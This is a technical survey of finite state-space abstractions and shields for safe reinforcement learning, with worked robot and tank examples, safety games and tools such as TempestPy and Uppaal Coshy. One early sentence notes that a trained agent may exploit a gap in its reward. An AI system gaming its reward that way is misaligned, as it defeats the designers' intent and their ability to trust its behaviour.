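# Finite abstractions of state spaces for safe reinforcement learning

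## What is a finite abstraction, and when is it sound?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Engineers apply the method to robots, vehicles and energy grids, whose states consist largely of continuous quantities such as position and speed. These systems have infinitely many possible states, so nobody can test them one at a time. A finite abstraction gathers the states into a finite number of groups and treats each group as a single abstract state. The groups form a graph, with an arrow from one group to another wherever the real system might make that move. A computer can search the whole graph, but how much the search proves about the real system depends on which arrows the graph contains.

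### The agent and its environment

The usual model of the learning loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as (S, A, T, r, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ (a probability density, if the states are continuous). The reward r(s, a) is the score for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards, so a reward of 1 received k steps from now counts as γᵏ. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives the agent an action for each state, or a probability for each action, and training is the search for a policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

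This definition does not distinguish a low score from a disaster. An untrained agent explores more or less at random and, as Krasowski and colleagues point out, executes undesired actions several times before it learns a good policy. These actions waste computing time in a simulator, but on a physical robot they may cause a collision. After training, the agent may still exploit a gap that the designer left in the reward, and even with a correct reward, its policy can fail in states unlike those it met in training.

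Krasowski and colleagues sort the remedies by how strongly they ensure safety. Soft constraints, such as a penalty for risk, discourage unsafe behaviour but don't guarantee safety. Probabilistic methods restrict the agent based on estimated risks but still occasionally allow unsafe actions. Hard guarantees exclude unsafe behaviour during both training and use, but they require a model that covers every safety-relevant aspect of the system. That model can be much simpler than the system, and a finite abstraction can serve as one.

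### What counts as safe

"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides what one must prove about a program into safety properties, which require that something never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines the two formally, treating a run of the system as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run in P. The violation therefore happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies P.

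"Never hit a wall" is a safety property, because once the robot hits a wall, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Sooner or later reach the charger" is a liveness property, because a robot that has not arrived after a million steps may still arrive. Adding a deadline, as in "reach the charger within 100 steps", turns the requirement into a safety property, because any violation is certain by step 100. Most real tasks combine the two, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

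A safety proof is not evidence that an agent does anything useful, since a robot that never moves satisfies "never hit a wall". Safety properties are attractive because the most common one, never entering an unsafe state, can be checked by determining whether the system can get from a starting state to an unsafe one. A computer can always determine this on a finite graph.

### From states to cells

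An abstraction begins with a map h that assigns an abstract state h(s) to every concrete state s, which is a state of the real system or of its full model. Abstract states made by dividing up the state space are called cells. For example, a map for a car could round position and speed down to whole metres and whole metres per second, so that a car at 12.7 m moving at 3.2 m/s lies in the cell (12, 3). Strictly, the abstraction is the map h, and concretisation is its inverse, h⁻¹, which takes a cell back to the set of all concrete states in it. Applying h and then h⁻¹ loses information, because the cell (12, 3) gives back only a rectangle of positions and speeds, not the car's exact state.

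An arrow goes from cell C to cell C′ under action a if a can take the system from at least one state in C to a state in C′, even if it cannot do so from any other state in C. Similarly, a cell is a starting cell if it contains at least one starting state, and unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state.

Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) gave this rule, without the actions, in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, for checking programs and hardware designs. They let an abstraction have more arrows than the rule requires, but not fewer, and they call an abstraction with exactly the required arrows minimal. The same action may take different states in a cell to different cells, so a cell can have several successors under that action even if the real system is deterministic.

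As a small example, a robot on a table has three states: the centre of the table, the rim, and the floor, which is unsafe. It has two actions, *work* and *retreat*. *Work* means sorting parts with its arm, which is harmless at the centre but tips the robot off the table at the rim. *Retreat* moves the robot to the centre if it is still on the table. The robot starts at the centre.

| State | *Work* leads to | Reward | *Retreat* leads to | Reward |
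|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Centre | 1 | Centre | 0 |
| Rim | Floor | 0 | Centre | 0 |
| Floor | Floor | 0 | Floor | 0 |

An abstraction can merge the centre and the rim into one cell, "table", and keep the floor as a separate cell. Under *retreat*, both table states lead to the centre, so the table cell's only arrow goes back to itself. Under *work*, the table cell has two arrows, one to itself because of the centre and one to the floor because of the rim.

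### What a sound abstraction proves

An abstraction is sound if it includes every behaviour of the concrete system that is relevant to the property. For a deterministic system with a fixed controller, *S^3* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as two covering conditions. First, the cells must cover all the states, and the starting cells must cover all the starting states. Second, every state that the system reaches in one step from a cell must lie in one of that cell's successor cells.

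If a sound abstraction has no path from a starting cell to an unsafe cell, the system cannot reach an unsafe state. To prove this, suppose it could. Then some run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ begins in a starting state and ends in an unsafe one. Replacing each state with its cell gives the sequence h(s₀), h(s₁), …, h(sₙ). The cell h(s₀) is a starting cell because it contains s₀, and h(sₙ) is unsafe because it contains sₙ. At each step, action aᵢ takes the system from a state in h(sᵢ) to a state in h(sᵢ₊₁), so by the transition rule there is an arrow between these cells under aᵢ. The cells therefore form a path from a starting cell to an unsafe cell, which contradicts the assumption that the abstraction has no such path.

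A simple search for the path begins with the starting cells and repeatedly adds the successors of every cell found so far, until a round adds nothing new. With N cells this takes at most N rounds, and the answer holds for runs of any length. In the example, a robot that always retreats stays in the table cell, so it never falls, even if it starts at the rim.

The argument relies only on the arrows that the rule requires, so it still holds if the abstraction has extra arrows but can fail if even one required arrow is missing. A sound abstraction is therefore usually an overapproximation, which means it contains all the real behaviours and possibly some that cannot happen.

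The converse fails because of those extra behaviours. If the robot starts at the centre and always chooses *work*, it stays there for ever and is safe. Yet the abstraction has an arrow under *work* from the table cell to the floor, so an unsafe cell is reachable. This path treats the robot as being at the centre when it enters the table cell and at the rim when it leaves, though no action moves it from one to the other. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) calls such a path a spurious counterexample and illustrates it with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. If green and yellow are merged into a single state "go", the step from green to yellow becomes an arrow from "go" to itself. The abstraction then has an endless run of red, go, go, go, in which red never returns, although the real light always turns red again. The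 paper's remedy is to refine the abstraction, splitting the abstract state that causes the spurious path until the path disappears.

So if the search finds no unsafe run, that proves the system has none, but if it finds one, that shows only that the system may have one. Godefroid explains in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking* that traditional abstractions of this kind can prove only universal properties, which are properties of all runs. For example, "no run hits the wall" carries over from the abstraction to the system, but "some run reaches the charger" does not, because the run that reaches it may be spurious.

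Proving that something can happen requires an underapproximation, which is a set or model that contains only real behaviours but may miss some. A log of test drives is a familiar example. A crash in the log proves that the car can crash, but a log without crashes doesn't rule out a crash on other drives. Godefroid describes models with two kinds of arrow, "may" and "must", which can both prove and disprove a property. A may arrow is the kind defined above. A must arrow from C to C′ requires that every state in C can reach C′. In the robot example, the arrow from table to table under *retreat* is a must arrow. The arrow from table to floor under *work* is only a may arrow, so it doesn't prove that the robot can fall.

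Soundness alone is easy to achieve. An abstraction that puts every state, safe and unsafe, into a single cell with an arrow to itself is sound, but it is too imprecise to be useful. The fewer spurious behaviours an abstraction contains, the more precise it is. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) distinguish sound abstractions from complete ones. With a complete abstraction, a controller meets the requirement on the abstraction if and only if it meets it on the real system. If the abstraction is only sound, failure to find a controller leaves open whether one exists.

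Smaller cells usually make an abstraction more precise, but the number of cells needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with 100 intervals per dimension has 10,000 cells for a two-dimensional state and a trillion for a six-dimensional one. Peper and colleagues therefore fix the number of cells and move the boundaries, searching for the placement that gives the least spurious behaviour. All the abstractions they search over are sound by construction.

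Random disturbances cause another problem for the some-state rule. If a gust of wind can be of any strength, the system can move from any cell to any other, so a search for a path to an unsafe cell will always find one. For stochastic systems, as Samari and colleagues explain, the abstraction usually keeps probabilities on its transitions and is itself a finite MDP, or an interval MDP if only bounds on the probabilities are available.

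### Abstract interpretation

This way of reasoning came to reinforcement learning from the analysis of computer programs, where it originated with Patrick and Radhia Cousot. In *Abstract interpretation* (1977), they proposed deriving facts about a program by interpreting it over abstract properties instead of its actual values. An analysis might track only the sign of each variable, for example, or its upper and lower bounds. They also showed that several apparently unrelated techniques of program analysis were instances of this construction.

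The theory has the same two maps as before. One, written α, takes a set of concrete values to an abstract value that contains it. The other goes back. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, who apply the theory to learned policies, write β for the way back, f for one step of the real system, f♯ for the abstract step, and s♯ for an abstract state. The condition for soundness is then

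β(f♯(s♯)) ⊇ { f(s) : s in β(s♯) }.

The right side is the set of states the system can reach in one step from any concrete state that s♯ represents. The left side is the set of states the abstract step allows for. The abstract step must cover every concrete step, and it may cover more. Clarke and colleagues note that h in their own work corresponds to α, and the inverse of h to the map back. The main visible difference is that abstract values may overlap, as the intervals [0, 2] and [1, 3] do, whereas the cells of a partition do not.

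Yang and colleagues give an example with intervals. A system starts at state 1. The policy chooses an action equal to the state it observes, but an adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5. The next state is the old state plus the action, plus mean-zero random noise, which can be ignored here. The first observation and action both lie in [0.5, 1.5], so the next state lies in [1.5, 2.5], and the second observation and action lie in [1, 3]. The reward at each step is the state plus the action, so the total over two steps lies between 4 and 8. Three of the adversary's possible choices, computed separately, give totals of 6, 5.9 and 5.1. A single interval calculation covers these and the infinitely many other choices.

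The bounds are exact in this case, but often they are not. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is zero, but interval arithmetic gives the sound but imprecise result [−1, 1] because it does not track that both operands are the same number. Patrick Cousot's introduction, *Abstract Interpretation*, explains that such imprecision causes false alarms in program analysis, and that no tool can be complete for programs in general because the underlying question is undecidable. Some tools do produce very few false alarms for particular families of programs and properties.

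Compilers typically used abstract interpretation to get rough facts about very large programs quickly. Clarke and colleagues used it to prove properties of behaviour over time. They built a finite model directly from a program's text, without constructing the full system, and then searched the model. In this way they verified an arithmetic circuit design with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

### Preserving reward is a different aim

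Reinforcement learning has its own tradition of state abstraction, often called state aggregation. It aims to speed up learning by finding a smaller MDP whose best policy also earns a high reward in the original MDP. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, survey the many criteria for grouping states and find that they differ in which aspect of behaviour they preserve.

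Bisimulation is among the strictest criteria for grouping states. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines two states as bisimilar if every action gives both the same immediate reward and the same probabilities of landing in each group. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) lists two looser criteria, which merge more states. Q\*-irrelevance groups states in which each action has the same value under optimal play, and π\*-irrelevance groups states that share an optimal action.

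Any of these can be right for reward but wrong for safety. In the robot example, the best action at the centre is *work*. On the floor no action earns any reward, so every action is optimal, including *work*. π\*-irrelevance therefore allows the centre and the floor to share a group, which preserves the best policy but puts the safest state together with the unsafe one.

A stricter criterion does not solve this problem, because it comes from what the reward measures. If *work* in the example instead earns 1 wherever the robot is, including on the floor, all three states are bisimilar and collapse into one without any loss of reward. The best policy in the collapsed model is always to work. This policy is also optimal in the original model, but it tips the robot onto the floor if the robot starts at the rim.

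*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) also computes the transitions of the small MDP differently, as weighted averages. Each state s in a group C has a weight ω(s), the weights in a group sum to 1, and the abstract probability of moving from C to C′ under a is the sum of ω(s) · T(s, a, s′) over all s in C and s′ in C′. If the centre has a weight of 0.99 and the rim 0.01, the abstract probability of falling from the table cell under *work* is 0.01, although the true probability is 0 at the centre and 1 at the rim. If the rim has a weight of zero, which the definition permits, the transition to the floor disappears, whereas the some-state rule keeps it whatever the weights.

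For their own purpose these averages work well. If grouped states have optimal action values within ε of each other, Abel and colleagues prove that the small model's best policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² of value in the original. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is a loss of at most 2 where the highest possible value is 10. (At γ = 0.99 the same ε gives a bound of 200 against a maximum of 100, and the theorem is then empty.)

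Penalizing falls in the reward helps, but an approximate criterion can still merge a safe state with a slightly risky one. Suppose two states are identical except that an action leads to a fall with probability 0 from one and 0.001 from the other. If values range from 0 to 10, this difference changes the action's value by less than 0.01, so the criterion above may merge the states even though "never falls" is true of only one. Peper and colleagues also note that methods that learn to aggregate states typically lack soundness guarantees.

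A sound abstraction can also rule out safe behaviour that earns reward. With the original rewards, the robot's two-cell abstraction is sound and precise enough to prove that *retreat* is always safe on the table, but not that *work* is. A shield, which restricts the agent to actions proved safe in the abstraction, would therefore allow only *retreat*, and the robot would earn nothing. Working at the centre for ever is just as safe and is worth 10 at γ = 0.9.

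A single abstraction can serve both purposes if it meets a stronger condition. Zhang and colleagues require all states in a group to produce the same observation and have the same probabilities of moving to each group. They prove that both safety predicates and value functions then carry over between the abstract and the concrete system. The observation has to include whatever matters, which here means the reward and a label for "on the floor". That label gives the floor its own group, and the centre and the rim separate because *work* takes them to different groups, so the robot keeps its original three states. In large systems, too, the condition often merges few or no states because, as Abel and colleagues observe, it is common for no two situations to be identical.

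## How does an abstraction tell an agent which actions are safe?

A shield lets the agent take an action only if the agent can stay safe forever afterwards, so checking only the next step is not enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The shield has to make the car slow down long before it reaches the edge. On a finite abstraction, a computer can solve a simple two-player game to find every action that leaves the agent a way to stay safe.

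### The safety game

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) describes a game played on the cells of a grid. When play is in cell C, the agent picks an action a, and an opponent then picks the next cell from Post(C, a), the set of all successor cells of C under a. The agent loses if play ever reaches a cell that contains an unsafe state.

The opponent stands for everything the agent cannot control and everything the abstraction leaves out, such as noise, other vehicles, and the state's exact position in its cell. Most applications have no real adversary, but a strategy that wins against an opponent free to choose any successor also wins when the successor is random.

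Let φ be the set of safe states. The computation starts with the cells that lie wholly inside φ and then deletes cells in rounds:

K₀ = { C : C ⊆ φ }

Kᵢ₊₁ = { C in Kᵢ : Post(C, a) ⊆ Kᵢ for at least one action a }

Each round deletes every cell where, whatever action the agent takes, the opponent can move the agent out of the surviving set. These deletions may leave a neighbouring cell with no action that keeps the agent in the set, and the next round then deletes that cell too. Deleted cells never return, so with N cells the process stops after at most N rounds, at a set K that another round would not change.

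Such a set is a fixed point, and K is the greatest one. The empty set is also a fixed point, but a useless one, so it matters that the process doesn't delete too much. Let G be any set of safe cells in which every cell has an action whose successors all lie in G. As long as no cell of G has been deleted, every cell of G still has an action whose successors all remain, so the rule keeps it. The process therefore never deletes a first cell from G, and K contains every such set.

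The shield then allows, in each cell C of K, the actions

ν(C) = { a : Post(C, a) ⊆ K }.

This is the most permissive shield for the abstraction, because any action it blocks would let the opponent move to a cell outside K and force a loss from there. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the same computation starting from the unsafe states. It keeps adding states from which the environment can force the agent into the set, which takes time linear in the size of the graph.

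To use the shield on the real system, the agent looks up the cell of its current state, so the allowed actions in a concrete state s are σ(s) = ν(h(s)). Brorholt and colleagues justify this with the theorem that if ν is safe for the abstraction, σ is safe for the system. As with path searches, the reason is that every step of the real system has an arrow in the abstraction. An allowed action taken in a cell of K therefore leads to a state whose cell is also in K, where the agent again has at least one allowed action.

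The theorem assumes that the system starts in a cell of K and that every required arrow is present. If a tool finds the arrows by simulation, it can miss some, so the guarantee is statistical.

### A tank worked through

Suppose the level in a tank must stay at least 1 and below 5. At each step, the agent can choose "on", which raises the level by 0.8 to 1.2, or "off", which lowers it by 0.8 to 1.2.

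This system is simple enough to solve without an abstraction. "On" is safe for levels below 3.8, because the level plus 1.2 must stay below 5. "Off" is safe for levels from 2.2 upwards, because the level minus 1.2 must be at least 1. Every level in [1, 5) therefore has at least one safe action, and both are safe in [2.2, 3.8). A good shield would allow both actions throughout that region.

Cells of width 2 starting at 0 are [0, 2), [2, 4) and [4, 6). Only [2, 4) lies wholly inside the safe set. From that cell, the action "on" leads to levels in [2.8, 5.2), so the opponent can pick [4, 6). The action "off" leads to levels in [0.8, 3.2), so the opponent can pick [0, 2). The first round therefore deletes [2, 4), which leaves no safe cells and so no shield.

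When cells have width 1, four of them lie inside the safe set. From [2, 3), "on" leads to [2.8, 4.2), which overlaps three cells, all in K₀. "Off" leads to [0.8, 2.2), which overlaps [0, 1), a cell outside K₀, so the shield blocks it. The same calculation leaves only "on" in [1, 2) and only "off" in [3, 4) and [4, 5). No cell is removed from K₀, but the agent has nothing left to learn because the shield allows only one action in each cell.

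Consider a cell of width 0.5 that begins at x. "On" leads to [x + 0.8, x + 1.7), and the highest cell that overlaps this range ends at x + 2. "On" is therefore allowed if x + 2 ≤ 5, so the highest cell that allows it is [3, 3.5). "Off" leads to [x − 1.2, x − 0.3), and the lowest cell that overlaps this range begins at x − 1.5. "Off" is therefore allowed if x − 1.5 ≥ 1, which holds for [2.5, 3) and every cell above it. In [2.5, 3.5), the agent can choose either action.

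With cells of width 0.2, "on" leads from the cell starting at x to [x + 0.8, x + 1.4), and "off" leads to [x − 1.2, x − 0.6). Both ranges begin and end on grid lines, so rounding them outwards to whole cells adds no states. "On" is allowed up to the cell [3.6, 3.8) and "off" from the cell [2.2, 2.4) upwards. These limits give the true free region.

| Cell width | Cells inside [1, 5) | "On" allowed | "Off" allowed | Both allowed |
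|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | nowhere | nowhere | nowhere |
| 1 | 4 | [1, 3) | [3, 5) | nowhere |
| 0.5 | 8 | [1, 3.5) | [2.5, 5) | [2.5, 3.5) |
| 0.2 | 20 | [1, 3.8) | [2.2, 5) | [2.2, 3.8) |

The tank is the same in every row, so failing to compute a shield does not show that none exists. The opponent may be winning with spurious moves. Similarly, the width-1 shield is the most permissive one for its four cells, but it still blocks many safe actions.

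The position of the cells matters as well as their size. If the cells of width 2 start at 1 instead of 0, they are [1, 3) and [3, 5). "On" takes the first to [1.8, 4.2) and "off" takes the second to the same range, so both cells remain safe. These two cells give the same shield as four cells of width 1. A grid of width 0.4 starting at 0 is finer than the grid of width 0.5, but it has no lines at 1 and 5, so it loses the levels in [1, 1.2) and [4.8, 5), which the coarser grid keeps. Switching to a finer grid can therefore make the shield worse, unless the new grid only splits the cells of the old one.

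The tank never needs a second round of deletions, but it would if a fault made "on" lower the level just as "off" does. At width 1, the first round would then delete [1, 2) and [2, 3), from which the level can drop below 1 in one step. The second round would delete the other two cells, because the level can fall from them into the two already deleted. The shield would correctly be empty, since neither action can keep the faulty tank from running low.

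### Shielding enters reinforcement learning

Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues later brought the idea to reinforcement learning, and in the same year Fulton and Platzer independently published a related method that uses a theorem prover.

Alshiekh and colleagues have the user write the abstraction as an automaton instead of laying a grid over known equations. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads one symbol per step. An observer function gives every concrete state a label, such as the water level rounded down to whole litres, and the automaton reads the labels and actions as they occur. To be sound, or "conservative" as they call it, the automaton must accept every sequence of labels and actions that the real environment can produce. The environment may have infinitely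 many states, and the user may know it only roughly.

A second automaton expresses the safety requirement, so the requirement can depend on past events. One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether or not it is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds, a rule that cannot be expressed as a set of permitted water levels. An automaton with six states tracks the valve's recent settings. Pairing these with the 100 states of the abstraction gives 600 game states, plus two special states, for a total of 602.

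The solved game gives a shield that prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres may flow in and none out. A closed valve must also stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres may drain, so if the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

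One of the two special states is an error state. The other, the "paradise state", covers observations that the abstraction rules out, and the agent wins automatically there. This stops the solver from blocking actions because of events assumed to be impossible. But if the tank springs a leak that the abstraction doesn't allow for, the shield no longer guarantees the tank's safety.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, they construct an environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far. In that environment, the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does next. The abstraction doesn't rule out this environment, so the shield would need a more precise abstraction to safely allow more actions.

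The experiments were small, and computing each shield took seconds. In a 9×9 grid world, a robot had to visit coloured areas in a given order without hitting a wall. Only the unshielded agents collected negative rewards, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster. A simulated car with eight distance sensors, driven by a neural network, had to circle a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In a maze game modelled on Pac-Man, the shielded agent cleared the board from the first episode. Shielded and unshielded agents found equally good policies for the hot-water tank, but the shielded ones found them much sooner.

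Shielding does not always speed up learning. In a longer version of the paper, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) also shielded an agent that played the submarine game Seaquest. The shield enforced two rules about when to surface, and the agent's learning performance stayed the same. The gain probably depends on how much of the task consists of avoiding danger. In a later demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver a package while a second drone tried to collide with it. Avoiding the second drone was the hard part, and the shield handled it. The shielded agent converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed and committed no violations, though the unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward.

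### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. In the 2017 version, Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding.

Acting before the choice amounts to removing the unsafe actions from the MDP. If the policy gives probabilities, the shield sets those of the unsafe actions to zero and rescales the rest. For a policy π and a set A(s) of allowed actions, Krasowski and colleagues write the probability of an allowed action a as

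π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s), with the sum over all b in A(s).

If three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is unsafe, the agent takes the other two with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The learning rule has to change as well. Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action and corrects it using the best value available in the next state s′. Under a mask, the correction is in proportion to

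r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a), with the maximum over the allowed actions b in s′.

If the maximum ran over all actions, the estimate would include rewards from actions the shield always blocks. Könighofer and colleagues point out that several common algorithms already have versions that accept a mask, but that adding mask support to other algorithms can be difficult.

A shield that acts after the agent chooses an action works with any learning algorithm, even with a policy that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. But if the agent chose action a and the shield executed b instead, the reward results from b, which complicates learning. The agent can credit the reward to b, as Könighofer and colleagues recommend. Krasowski and colleagues note, however, that this suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions their current policy did not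 choose, better than on-policy algorithms, which are designed to learn from the current policy's choices. The agent can also credit the reward to a, with or without a penalty for needing correction.

Alshiekh and colleagues reduce the shield's interference by having the agent rank several actions instead of submitting one. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses its own only if every ranked action is unsafe. In a 15×9 grid world with a moving obstacle, the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. Agents that submitted a single action or were penalized for corrections found worse paths.

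In contrast, Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty for each intervention improved training when they tested five learning algorithms on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. The tasks may explain the difference. A balanced pendulum is far from the edge of the safe set, so a penalty for approaching the edge also pushes the agent towards its goal. In a grid world, the shortest path can run right beside a wall or an obstacle, so the same penalty can push the agent off that path. In the pendulum and quadrotor tests, replacing unsafe actions did better on average than masking them or moving them to the nearest safe action, although replacement is the simplest of the three methods.

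### During training or only in deployment

An engineer can use a shield from the first training step or add it after training. The terms "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" have two meanings in the literature. Könighofer and colleagues use them for shields that act before and after the agent chooses an action, whereas Brorholt and colleagues use them for shielding from the start of training and shielding only in deployment.

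If the agent learns on a physical machine, the shield has to be on from the start. In a simulator, there is an argument for allowing crashes. Könighofer and colleagues note that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise and understand its task, and that a restrictive shield can hinder exploration.

The experiments of Brorholt and colleagues nevertheless favour shielding during training over adding a shield afterwards. In one, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. Agents that trained for 12,000 episodes without a shield and received one afterwards had an average cost of 11,371 when the shield picked at random among the safe actions, and 10,768 when its picks were optimised for low cost. Agents that had trained under the shield had a cost of 6,912, 39% below the first figure. An agent that trains without a shield can come to rely on actions that the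 shield later forbids, and choosing better replacements recovers only a little of the lost performance. Such an agent may also repeatedly propose the same unsafe action and be overruled, which causes jerky back-and-forth motion in control systems.

Alshiekh and colleagues observe that when a shield stays on throughout, it and the environment together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with the shield. This holds as long as the shield's rule for choosing replacement actions does not change over time and the agent can observe the shield's internal state where it matters.

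*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that an agent trained with a safety filter still converges to an optimal safe policy. The filter works on the original states, not on an abstraction, and it must intervene if and only if an action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. Any policy run with this filter is equivalent to some safe policy in the original environment and earns the same reward. A safe policy never triggers the filter, so it earns the same reward with or without it. The best reward achievable with the filter therefore equals the best that a safe policy can achieve without it, and a policy within ε of the best with the filter is within ε of the best safe policy. In tests on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, the filtered agents had no violations during training, and their final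 performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

A shield from a finite abstraction meets the condition only if it blocks no safe action. In the tank example, the shield of width 0.2 meets the condition, so the theorem applies to it. The shield of width 0.5 doesn't, because it forbids "off" at a level of 2.3, where "off" is safe. By the same reasoning, an agent using that shield can still approach the best policy the shield allows, but this may be worse than the best safe policy. The shield of width 1 allows only one policy, whether or not that policy yields any reward. The precision of an abstraction thus limits the reward an agent can get, however long it trains.

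A shield also has to stay on after training. An agent trained with unsafe actions masked has never tried them, so it hasn't learned to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude the same about a shield that replaces unsafe actions. If the agent receives the replacement's reward when it chooses an unsafe action, its final policy may well include unsafe choices that were harmless only because the shield corrected them. Penalizing the agent for each correction doesn't guarantee that its final policy will avoid unsafe choices.

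### What tools offer in 2026

For years, adding a shield to a training program took considerable work. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) say this is why practitioners had seldom used the method. Their earlier tool, Tempest, ran from the command line and produced a table that users had to load into their programs by hand. Users also had to model the environment in a language few machine-learning practitioners know, that of PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic systems.

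Their new library, TempestPy, connects Tempest to Gymnasium, the standard Python interface for learning environments. With it comes MiniGridSafe, an extension of a popular collection of small grid worlds that adds slippery floors, unreliable controls and other moving actors. There the whole procedure takes three steps:

1. One command translates the grid world into a PRISM model. If the world contains other actors, the model is a game in which they act as opponents.
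2. A "shield factory" computes, once and before training, the risk of every action in every state. This is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after the action if the agent then acts as safely as it can. The user sets a safety threshold, and a threshold of zero gives the kind of shield described in this section.
3. A wrapper around the environment gives the learning algorithm a list of allowed actions at every step. A second wrapper is available that replaces unsafe actions after the choice.

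Pranger and Könighofer tested this in a world where the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. They set the threshold to zero and used five training runs. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it, and the number of catches rose steadily throughout training.

For continuous systems, *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) adds grid-based shields to the modelling tool Uppaal. The user specifies the safety property, the range of each variable and the number of cells, and can then train an agent under the resulting shield in the same program. The user also decides whether leaving the grid counts as safe, unsafe or an error. Counting it as safe makes the shield more permissive but removes protection beyond the grid.

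The tool can also shrink a shield by merging neighbouring cells that allow the same actions. For a model of a voltage converter, the tool computed a shield with 136,800 cells in 24 minutes, then reduced it to 571 rectangular regions in another 21 seconds. The smaller shield allows exactly the same actions and fits more easily on an embedded device.

Scale and modelling remain the main obstacles. Tempest stores every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. Könighofer and colleagues report that the most advanced shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Outside MiniGridSafe, users of TempestPy have to build the abstract model themselves, along with a function that maps each observation to an abstract state.

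## How are the transitions between cells found, and what does sampling them lose?

Solving the safety game takes little time once the arrows between the cells are known. Finding the arrows is the hard part, because a single state in a cell is enough to require an arrow and every cell holds infinitely many states. For the tank, adding or subtracting at the two ends of an interval was enough to find every successor, but most systems that engineers want to control are not so simple.

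### Why no program can always find the exact arrows

A hybrid system has a state that changes smoothly most of the time and occasionally jumps. Brorholt and colleagues (2023) use a bouncing ball as their running example. Every 0.1 seconds the agent chooses whether to hit the ball, which has an effect only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The ball must never come to rest on the ground. If the agent does not hit it, a ball at height p with upward velocity v reaches height p + vt − 4.905t² after t seconds of flight, with velocity v − 9.81t. If it strikes the ground with velocity v′, it leaves with velocity −βv′, where β is a random number between 0.85 and 0.97.

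There is an arrow from C to C′ if a ball that starts at some (p, v) in C is in C′ after 0.1 seconds of flight. There is also an arrow if, for some (p, v) in C, some t ≤ 0.1 and some β, the ball bounces at time t and is in C′ at the end of the 0.1 seconds. These conditions involve only polynomials, so an algorithm can decide whether such values exist, though it may need doubly exponential time. If the dynamics include trigonometric functions, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

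Reachability can also be undecidable for systems with much simpler dynamics. A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with clocks that all run at the same speed, and an algorithm can determine which of its states are reachable. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes reachability undecidable.

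A shield needs less than full reachability, because each arrow covers only the time until the agent's next decision. In *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time*, Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2011) studied reachability within a time limit for systems in which each variable's rate of change stays between two constants. The problem is decidable if no rate is negative, but it remains undecidable if rates can be both positive and negative. Even a short period can contain any number of jumps. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming at most one bounce per period.

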